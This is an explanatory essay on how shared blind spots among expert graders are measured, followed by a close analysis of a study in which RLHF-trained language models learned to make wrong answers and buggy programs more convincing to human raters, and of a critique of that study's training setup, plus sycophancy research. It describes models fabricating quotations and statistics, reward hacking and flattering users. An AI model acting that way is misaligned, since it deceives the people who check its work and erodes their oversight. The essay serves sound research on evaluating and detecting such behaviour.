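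AI models seem to share more errors with each other than with people. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) cites a comparison of doctors and language models on 2,133 written medical cases, in which the models' errors resembled each other more than they resembled the doctors' errors.

The overlap is still substantial in some tasks. Jiang, Gandomkar and colleagues (2024), in *AI for interpreting screening mammograms*, tested two AI models on cancers that two radiologists had missed but a later review judged visible. The models caught most of these cancers (83% and 80%), but caught more of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening (90% and 87%), so the missed cancers were somewhat harder for the models too.

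Amoei and colleagues recommend measuring this overlap in a hospital by having doctors and the AI model judge the same cases separately. In their hypothetical example of 1,000 cases, doctors are wrong in 9.5% and the model in 7.5%. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong in 0.71% of cases, but both are wrong in 1.5%, about twice as many. They suggest rejecting a model if the overlap exceeds a limit such as 1.2 times the rate expected from independent errors. Proving that the overlap is below the limit takes a lot of data. Even a model whose errors were independent would pass only 3% of audits with 1,000 cases and 60% of audits with 20,000.

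### Where shared blind spots come from

Shared training teaches experts what to look for and what to ignore. In *The invisible 800-pound gorilla*, Robson and Tangen (2023) asked fingerprint analysts and novices to compare pairs of prints. For some participants, a print in the last pair had a large gorilla hidden in it, drawn to look like ridges thickened by extra pressure. Only 2 of 20 experts noticed the gorilla, compared with 9 of 20 novices, although the experts spent about twice as long on the pair. Analysts learn to disregard differences in pressure, which helps them match prints but probably made them less likely to see the gorilla.

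The gorilla was irrelevant to the task, and the experts were much better than the novices at the task, judging 93% of pairs correctly compared with 69%. The result also doesn't show that experts are generally less observant. *Does Expertise Reduce Rates of Inattentional Blindness?* (Ekelund, Fernsund and colleagues, 2022) combined 14 studies and found that 56% of experts and 62% of novices missed unexpected things in plain view, a difference that could be due to chance. Expertise therefore gives little reliable protection against flaws that nobody expects.

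Instructions can focus every expert on the same thing, so that they all miss something else. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* describes an experiment in which 24 radiologists searched chest scans for lung nodules. Twenty failed to report an image of a gorilla 48 times the size of an average nodule, and eye tracking showed that 12 of them had looked straight at it. Experts told to check an AI model's calculations may similarly overlook a false assumption in the first sentence of its answer.

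Shared reference material can also lead experts to agree on a wrong grade. In *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (Ma, Cojocaru et al., 2025), five experts graded AI-written proofs from 0 to 7. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had also written some of the proofs, produced a marking scheme for each problem, and the experts held a calibration phase to align their grading. When more than one expert graded a proof, their scores were within a point of each other 87.5% of the time.

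Much of that agreement may reflect real accuracy, since the marking schemes drew on human solutions and the experts could credit other approaches. But the experts judged only about 85% of the schemes reasonable and high-quality. If a scheme left out a necessary step, experts who relied on it could all give full marks to a proof with the same gap. Calibration would then increase their agreement without improving the scheme.

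An AI judge can also pick up an expert's mistakes if it sees the expert's answer first. Amoei and colleagues cite an analysis of 58 cases in which an AI model listed all of a doctor's proposed diagnoses 48% of the time when it answered second, but only 3% when it answered first. Earlier answers may have influenced the later experts in the Mayfield case in the same way.

### Looking for flaws that every expert missed

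Planted flaws can reveal a shared blind spot if researchers record which experts miss each one. Suppose three experts, each with a catch rate of 85%, check 100 planted flaws. If their errors are independent, there will probably be no flaw that all three miss, since the expected number is 0.3. If their errors are concentrated as in the panel above, all three will miss the same eight or so flaws.

An average catch rate doesn't show whether reviewers miss the same errors. *A guide to performing a peer review of randomised controlled trials* describes an experiment in which a medical journal added nine major errors to papers and sent them to 607 reviewers, who found an average of 2.6. The experiment used three papers, each reviewed by between 418 and 522 people, according to *Keep calm and carry on*. If each reviewer had an independent 29% chance of finding each error, three reviewers would together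 find about 64% of the errors, but if every reviewer found the same two or three obvious errors, three reviewers would find hardly more than one reviewer would. This kind of experiment also can't test whether reviewers miss kinds of flaws that researchers don't know about, because researchers have to plant the errors.

Graders from another field, or with another method, may find errors that the panel can't. A statistician might catch an invalid statistical test in a medical report that three doctors approved. In the Oslo screening trial described in *Discordant and false-negative interpretations at digital breast tomosynthesis*, two readings of ordinary mammograms found 175 cancers between them. Two readings that used three-dimensional images found 55 more in the same women.

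But graders who differ from the rest of a panel can also be less accurate. When Hossain and colleagues added five weaker AI judges to six stronger ones, the panel went from being equivalent to about 1.9 independent judges to 3.8, and the accuracy of its majority vote rose from 90% to 91.5%. The panel of three strong judges still did better, at 93.3%. Outside graders may therefore be more useful if they raise objections for specialists to check than if they vote as equals.

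Machine checks avoid many human blind spots because they don't depend on a reader's attention. Ron and colleagues ran a million test cases and found failures in programs that had passed all 200 initial tests. Checking a proof by computer can reveal a gap that every referee missed. But people still have to specify what the machine checks. If the reference program contains the same mistake as the program under test, or the formal statement of a theorem differs from the intended one, the check can pass flawed work.

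Later outcomes provide another check on expert judgment, since a program may crash in use or an event may prove a forecast wrong. This evidence is limited because many flaws never cause a visible problem, and some problems have causes that a reviewer couldn't have seen. In Martiniussen and colleagues' study of 487,118 Norwegian women, both radiologists had passed the mammograms of 735 women who developed cancer before their next screening. If 20–25% of those cancers were visible on the mammograms, as in the reviews the study cites, both radiologists missed between 147 and 184 of them.

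Researchers who can't wait for outcomes sometimes use capture–recapture, a method that biologists use to count animals. Suppose one reviewer finds 60 flaws, another finds 50, and 40 are on both lists. The second reviewer found two-thirds of the first reviewer's flaws. If they also found two-thirds of all flaws, the total is

60 × 50 / 40 = 75

The reviewers found 70 different flaws out of an estimated total of 75, so an estimated five remain. But if there are another 30 flaws that neither reviewer can see, the lists and their overlap don't change, so the estimate is still 75 when the true total is 105. The estimate can also be too high if the reviewers concentrate on different parts of the work and so find few of the same flaws.

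The screening studies show how far such estimates can fall short. In Oslo, the two readings of ordinary mammograms found 146 and 152 cancers, with 123 in common, which gives an estimated total of about 180. The three-dimensional images raised the number found to 230. In Norway, both radiologists flagged 2,327 cancers found at screening, and only one flagged another 697. If the 697 were split evenly between first and second readers, capture–recapture would predict that both had missed about 52. Later diagnoses suggest that they missed 147 to 184, roughly three times as many.

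## How studies of misleading models built their reference labels

Errors that many graders share are most worrying when training rewards a model for causing them. In the main experiment on whether RLHF does this, presented at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2025, Wen and colleagues measured how often raters approved flawed outputs before and after training. Their reference labels didn't require an expert to read the outputs.

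### Correctness, approval and the training score

Wen and colleagues distinguish three rewards: R* is whether an output is correct, R^human is whether a person with limited time approves it, and R^train is the score that training maximises. Because R^train is modelled on human judgement, including its weaknesses, the researchers expected training to raise approval even if correctness stayed the same. They call this outcome U-Sophistry, with the U for "unintended".

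The researchers tested models on two tasks. For the reading task, a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters answered questions from QuALITY and wrote an argument for each answer. The researchers kept only two of each question's four options, the correct answer and the most popular wrong one. For the programming task, a DeepSeek model of the same size wrote Python programs for problems from APPS, a collection taken from coding websites. The researchers first trained both models to imitate existing answers or programs, then trained them further with reinforcement learning.

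The reading experiments used two reward models. One was trained on people's judgments of answers and arguments about QuALITY passages, and the other on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users choose the better of two models' replies.

There were too few human ratings of programs to train a reward model, so the researchers ran a pilot to see how people judge programs. Raters wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. The researchers therefore rewarded the model for passing the two simplest APPS tests for each problem, meaning the two that most of the initial model's programs passed. This reward had a correlation of 0.59 with raters' verdicts, compared with 0.49 for passing every test. The correlation between two raters' verdicts was 0.63.

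### What the raters did

The raters for the reading task were 35 native English speakers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students. They had three minutes to read the passage and the model's argument and decide which answer was correct. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering judged the programs. They had ten minutes per program and could run it on their own tests. Raters didn't know which model had produced an output, and none saw the same question twice.

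The researchers first hired 45 readers and 20 programmers and gave each a trial with ten outputs. They dropped readers with very low accuracy, especially those who blindly agreed with the model, and programmers who cheated or were careless. An unscreened group would probably have approved even more flawed outputs.

Raters chose one of five confidence levels from 0% to 100%, and anything above 50% counted as approval. A correct verdict on a program earned $9 at full confidence and $4 at 75%. A wrong verdict earned $1 at full confidence and $2 at 75%, and an unsure one earned $2. A rater who thought a program was 60% likely to be correct could therefore expect $5.80 for claiming certainty and $3.20 for claiming 75% confidence. Claiming certainty always paid best on average, so the confidence levels aren't real probabilities, as Wen and colleagues acknowledge. The yes-or-no verdicts are more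 trustworthy because raters still earned most by getting them right.

### More approval without more correct answers

On the reading task, training raised approval by 6.0 percentage points with the reward model built for that task and by 9.4 points with the Chatbot Arena reward model. For programs, it raised approval by 14.3 points. Correctness barely rose in any of the three settings.

Raters also made more mistakes. With the task-specific reward model, their error rate on reading-task outputs rose from 42.9% to 58.5%, which is worse than chance. With the Chatbot Arena reward model, it rose from 40.8% to 48.2%. Their error rate on programs rose from 31.3% to 45.7%.

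The false positive rate rose from 41.0% to 65.1% with the task-specific reward model and from 46.7% to 70.2% with the Chatbot Arena one. For programs, it rose from 29.6% to 47.9%.

These rates come from fairly small samples. If each rate covers about 100 questions, as the sampling plan implies, and each output received one verdict, the margin of error for each increase is about 13 points. All three increases are larger than that, and most raters made more mistakes on the trained model's outputs, including 90% of those who judged programs. The raters weren't trying less hard either. The reading raters used their full three minutes for both models, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds versus 540).

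The programmers' notes suggest why they did worse. The trained model's flawed programs often passed all three to five tests a programmer wrote, while the initial model's usually failed the first. The trained model also wrote more tangled code with fewer helper functions, so the programmers had to rely more on their tests. In one case, its program passed all of the programmer's tests but only 26.8% of the APPS tests. The initial model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the APPS tests, but programmers could easily find its mistake.

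### Labels that a persuasive argument can't change

Wen and colleagues chose two tasks for which they could determine R* automatically. For the reading task, they used answers that QuALITY's untimed readers had established years earlier. In the programming task, a program counted as correct if it passed every APPS test for its problem, and each problem had 34 tests on average.

The QuALITY readers had only the passage and the question, so the models couldn't influence the reading labels. An expert who grades an output has to read its argument and may find it convincing. Every output also had a label, whether or not raters approved it, which avoids partial verification bias.

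QuALITY's answer key may be wrong on some of the 6.5% of four-option questions where new untimed readers disagreed with it. If the key is wrong, a rater who approves the better answer counts as having been fooled.

A more serious limitation is that the reading labels cover only the choice of answer, so a model that picks the right option and supports it with an invented quotation gets full credit. With two options, a model that guesses will be right half the time.

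In the experiment, models often invented evidence both before and after training, but raters found the trained models' inventions more convincing. In one case, a trained model defended a wrong answer about academic publishing with fabricated statistics, and the rater cited the statistics as a reason for agreeing.

Suppose a model gives 50 wrong answers and 50 right ones, but supports 20 of the right ones with invented quotations. Raters approve 25 of the wrong answers and 15 of the right answers with invented quotations. Measured against the answer key, the false positive rate is 25/50, or 50%. A panel that also failed outputs for inventing evidence would count 70 flawed outputs, of which raters approved 40, so the rate would be 57%. If training taught the model to invent more evidence for its right answers too, grading against the answer key wouldn't detect the change.

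Wen and colleagues asked raters which answer was correct, so the reference labels match that question. The labels don't show whether someone could safely rely on the model's argument.

### Comparing only shared mistakes

Wen and colleagues calculated false positive rates only on questions that both the initial and the trained model got wrong. Otherwise, a change in which questions the model got wrong could look like a change in how convincing it was.

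Suppose the initial model makes 50 mistakes that are easy to spot and 50 that are hard to spot. Raters approve 20% of the easy ones and 60% of the hard ones, for a false positive rate of 40%. Training then fixes 40 of the easy mistakes and changes nothing else. Raters approve 32 of the remaining 60 mistakes (2 easy and 30 hard), or 53%. The rate has risen by 13 points although no output has become more convincing. On the 60 questions that both models get wrong, the rate is 53% before and after training.

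This restriction probably also explains why the initial reading model has two false positive rates, 41.0% and 46.7%. The two trained models made different mistakes, so the set of questions that the initial model also got wrong was different for each.

The comparison is easiest to interpret for reading, where each question has only two options. When both models are wrong, they must have chosen the same answer, so raters were judging two arguments for the same false conclusion. A mistake in the answer key would affect both models equally and couldn't by itself create the increase. If 6.5% of the labels were wrong and raters approved the disputed answers equally often for both models, the true increase with the task-specific reward model would be about 25.8 points instead of 24.1.

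The programming comparison is less controlled, because two wrong programs for the same problem can have different bugs. The initial model's program might fail on every input, while the trained model's fails only on very large ones. Raters would approve the trained model's program more often because it is closer to correct, even if both programs were equally easy to read.

The restriction also leaves out questions that the initial model got right and the trained model got wrong. If training caused new mistakes that were especially persuasive or obvious, they would affect the overall error rate but not the false positive rate.

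### Wrong programs that pass every test

The programming labels are only as reliable as the APPS tests. Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Coding Challenge Competence With APPS*, reported an average of 21.2 tests per problem in the test set, but some problems had only two. When they checked the programs by the model GPT-Neo that had passed these short sets of tests, eight of the 12 that passed two tests were wrong, as was one of the six that passed three.

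Hendrycks and colleagues correctly concluded that the false positive rate was below 1%, since only eight of the 886 wrong programs GPT-Neo wrote for the two-test problems passed. But only 12 programs passed on these problems, so the false approval share was 8/12, or 67%. Most of GPT-Neo's programs were so poor that even two tests were enough to reject them.

The most widely quoted figure for APPS is also a false approval share. In *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode*, Li, Choi and colleagues (2022) examined one passing program for each of 50 APPS problems that one of their models had apparently solved. Of these programs, 60% were wrong and 70% were either wrong or too slow. With only 50 programs, the true share of wrong ones could plausibly be from 46% to 72%.

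Li and colleagues had also let their model try each problem 10,000 times, which gave wrong programs many chances to pass by luck. If one wrong program in 5,000 passes, 10,000 wrong attempts will produce about two false passes. A model that makes only one attempt at each problem will have fewer.

Random tests miss some errors because the inputs that reveal them are rare. *HARDTESTGEN* (He, Choi and colleagues, 2025) describes a problem about adding up distances in a tree, a branching structure of connected points. A simple method that walks every path is fast on random trees because they are shallow. It exceeds the time limit only when the tree is a long chain, so the test writer has to include one deliberately.

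Larger and better test sets reduce the problem but don't remove it. *CodeContests-O* (2026) reports that two improved collections each rejected about 89% of wrong programs and passed the rest. In *CodeHacker*, Shi, Yin and colleagues (2026) compared the verdicts of one of these collections, CodeContests+, with the programs' true labels and found about 6,000 disputed cases.

LiveCodeBench, a newer benchmark with tests from programming contests, does better. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026) took 216 repaired programs that had passed these tests and submitted them to the official judge of LeetCode, a coding website. The judge rejected four, or 1.9%. The paper also cites another check, in which 6.5% of 101 examples were false passes.

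These figures give a rough idea of the possible error in the misleading-model experiment, though none applies directly to its programs. Suppose 35 programs in 100 pass every test. If 0.9% of wrong programs pass, as with GPT-Neo on two-test problems, about one of the 35 is wrong. If 11% of wrong programs pass, about eight of the 35 are wrong. If 60% of passing programs are wrong, the number is 21.

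### How test errors affect the programming results

These errors have a limited effect on the false positive rate because Wen and colleagues calculated it only from programs that had failed at least one test. A program that fails a valid test is wrong, so raters who approved it were mistaken. The calculation leaves out wrong programs that passed every test, and raters who write two or three simple tests would probably approve most of those too. The actual false positive rates are therefore probably higher than the reported ones, both before and after training.

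Weak tests are also unlikely to explain why correctness barely rose, because they would tend to overstate the trained model's improvement. Training rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests. On an APPS problem with only two tests, the label and the reward would be based on the same tests, so a model that learned to pass them without solving the problem would seem to have improved.

Tests that reject correct programs would be a bigger problem, because a rater who rightly approved one would be counted as fooled. Hendrycks and colleagues assume this never happens in APPS, since the tests come from websites with many users. But a problem may have several acceptable outputs, such as the same set of numbers in a different order. In He and colleagues' dataset, 25.4% of problems needed a special program to recognise equivalent outputs. According to *CodeContests-O*, the tests in that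 dataset accepted only 68% of correct programs. Nobody has published a similar figure for the APPS programs these raters judged, so some of the raters' apparent mistakes may have been correct approvals.

### The dispute over the training

In December 2025, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argued in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that the original study's training was too unrealistic to show what ordinary RLHF does. They had inspected the experiment's code while trying to build on it.

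The reward models for the reading task received the question, the two options and the model's argument, but not the story. They could therefore assess whether the argument sounded plausible, but not whether it was true.

The model in training saw only the beginning of each story, at most 482 tokens (pieces of words) out of about 5,000 on average. Chandna and colleagues had GPT-4o check these shortened stories, and it judged that 88.6% of those in the training set and 86.4% of those in the validation set lacked the information needed to answer the questions. A model in that position can do little except guess and make the guess sound good. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the original training, their models each favored one letter, A or B, and gave it about 98% of the time.

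The programming task had a milder version of the problem. Roughly a third of the problem descriptions lost their endings because they were too long, and the model's programs were limited to 384 tokens. Chandna and colleagues suggest that this limit may have encouraged dense code, which is harder for raters to follow, but they didn't test this.

They then reran the reading task with the Chatbot Arena type of reward model, giving the full story to both the reward model and the model in training. Llama 2 couldn't handle such long texts, so they switched to Llama 3.1. They also changed the instructions and had the model reason before choosing an answer. Accuracy rose with the training score, from about 49% to 72%, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original experiment.

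To see how much the missing text mattered, they kept the new model and instructions but shortened the stories again and hid them from the reward model. Accuracy stayed close to guessing, but it didn't fall as the training score rose, so there was no reward hacking by their definition. Access to the story therefore explains most of the gain in accuracy, while the new model or the new instructions were enough to remove the reward hacking.

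The rerun had no human raters, so it doesn't show whether the new model's mistakes were easier or harder to spot. A model that answers 72% of questions correctly could still argue for its wrong answers more persuasively than before. Chandna and colleagues argue that a model has to exploit its reward model before it can learn to fool people, so misleading outputs are less likely without reward hacking. That is plausible, but only human raters could confirm it. The critics also didn't rerun the programming task or the reading task with the task-specific reward model.

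### The original authors' response

Wen and colleagues replied that they had made the reward models flawed on purpose, to imitate flawed supervision. They said that people with little time can't check a long article either, and that earlier experiments had also withheld the text from judges. They added that shortening texts is common in training software, and that many companies lack the computing power to avoid it.

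They also defended the word "unintended". They had never told the models to deceive anyone, shown them examples of deception or explicitly rewarded it. They thought the reward models' flaws differed enough from human raters' weaknesses that the trained models' success at fooling people was not built into the design. But they accepted that intention is a matter of degree and that people could reasonably draw the line elsewhere.

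The reply is convincing about intention but less so about realism. The human raters had three minutes with the whole passage and could search it for a quotation, while the reward models had no access to the passage. In the earlier experiments that withheld the text, judges had other help, such as an opposing debater or a tool that confirmed whether quotations were genuine. The original paper describes its training as a standard RLHF pipeline without mentioning that the reward models couldn't see the stories.

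Chandna and colleagues agree that optimising for human feedback clearly creates an incentive to mislead people, and say this has already happened in products trained on user feedback. Carroll also co-wrote *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). But users rate answers to their own questions and may reward a model for pleasing them, while developers pay annotators to judge other people's conversations, so the critics think evidence about one group may not apply to the other.

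### Which findings depend on the labels

The critique concerns how the researchers trained the models, not how they labelled the outputs. The finding that raters approved more of the trained models' wrong outputs still holds, because it depends on the reference labels and the raters' verdicts. Even if the training was unrealistic, these raters found the resulting models' mistakes harder to catch.

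The finding that correctness barely improved also depends on the labels. It is probably accurate for these models, but at least for reading, a simple explanation is that a model without access to the relevant part of a story has little chance of answering better.

Whether ordinary RLHF has the same effect depends on the training. Even perfect expert grades for every output from the original experiment would not settle this, because the outputs would still come from the same models. Researchers would need to train a model with the full text and then have people judge its mistakes.

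Wen and colleagues ran one comparison that helps identify the cause. They trained models directly on R* and repeated the human evaluation on 160 of the 250 questions. Correctness rose, and the false positive rate increased much less than it had when the reward imitated human judgement. This supports their view that the flawed reward, rather than reinforcement learning in general, made the mistakes more convincing.

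The comparison is weaker for reading than for programming. The reading model trained on R* was not rewarded for good explanations, so its explanations were generally unconvincing and led many raters to choose "unsure". These verdicts counted as disagreement, which lowered the false positive rate. The rise in correctness suggests that the reading model could learn something useful when its reward depended on the right answer. If this run also used the shortened stories, the model may have picked up clues from their openings or from the wording of the options.

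### Labels in studies of sycophancy

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, asked whether people prefer a response that agrees with a false belief to one that corrects it. They compiled 266 misconceptions and had a model write one paragraph refuting each misconception and one defending it. Five crowd workers chose the better paragraph in each pair without looking anything up. They usually preferred the refutation, but less reliably for harder misconceptions.

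The researchers explicitly told the model to deceive people when it wrote paragraphs defending misconceptions. They then generated 4,096 versions of each of these paragraphs and kept the one that a preference model (also called a reward model) scored highest. The experiment therefore shows that people can believe persuasive falsehoods, but it does not show that ordinary training teaches a model to write them.

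| Study and task | Source of truth | Time | Blinding | Items covered | Known label error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues, reading | Answers that QuALITY's readers agreed on in advance | No limit for labels, 3 minutes for raters | Labels predate the outputs; raters didn't know the model | All 250 sampled questions, for each model | New readers disagreed with 6.5% of answers |
| Wen and colleagues, programming | Passing every APPS test | Automatic labels, 10 minutes for raters | Raters didn't know the model | All 250 sampled problems, for each model | 60% of passing programs were wrong in a different sample of 50 |
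| Sharma and colleagues, misconceptions | A list from two published sources and GPT-4 | No limit reported | Raters saw only the prompt and the two responses | All 266 pairs, with five raters each | Some "misconceptions" may be true; nobody measured how many |

The misconceptions have the weakest source of truth of the three. About 75 came from TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common false beliefs, and about 50 from *Maintenance Phase*, a podcast about health and diet fads. GPT-4 generated the rest, which one of the researchers checked using web searches and GPT-4. If GPT-4 wrongly classed a true statement as false, it could have both generated the statement and helped to confirm it as a misconception. Sharma and colleagues warn that some of the statements may be true and recommend more thorough fact-checking for a definitive study.

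Some of the statements are hard to label. One is that the Weight Watchers programme is "sensible and long-standing". It is long-standing, since the company dates from the 1960s, but whether it is sensible is a matter of opinion. Another is that an exponential always grows faster than a polynomial. That is false if "always" includes small numbers or shrinking exponentials, but a mathematician might accept it as a loose description of long-run growth.

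Wrong labels are probably most common among the hardest misconceptions, where the raters did worst. The researchers measured difficulty by the probability Claude 2 assigned to a statement being true, so a true statement listed by mistake would tend to land in the hardest group. Suppose five of the 33 statements in that group are true, and raters prefer the defence for 30% of the 28 real misconceptions and 80% of the five true statements. The study would then report that people preferred the false response 38% of the time, when the real figure was 30%.

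### When the label and the question don't match

Sharma and colleagues also looked for sycophancy in existing preference data. They used GPT-4 to describe 15,000 pairs of responses using 23 features, such as how truthful each response was and whether it matched the user's beliefs, then estimated how much each feature affected people's choices. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors, although no single feature changed the chance that people preferred a response by more than about 6 percentage points.

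The label in that analysis records agreement with the user, which isn't a fault when the user is right. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) re-examined the question with a grader that considered whether the user's claim was valid. Across three collections of human preferences, the responses people preferred were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common. The strongest preferences for agreement often occurred where agreement was appropriate, so some of the apparent preference for flattery probably reflected a preference for correct answers.

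A label can also be too narrow for the grader's task. *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026) tested AI judges on answers that might repeat a planted false claim. The label recorded only whether an answer repeated that claim, but the judges could flag any error, so flagging an answer that avoided the claim counted as a false alarm. People reviewed 25 of these cases and found no clear false alarms. In 22 the judge had found a different error, in two the label was wrong, and one was unclear.

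The same thing could happen to an expert panel that re-graded the reading outputs. Suppose the experts grade 100 correct answers and fail 20 because their supporting arguments invent quotations. A researcher who compared the experts' verdicts with QuALITY's answer key would record a false alarm rate of 20%, even if all 20 objections were valid. To score the panel fairly, the researcher would need a second label showing whether each argument's evidence appears in the passage.
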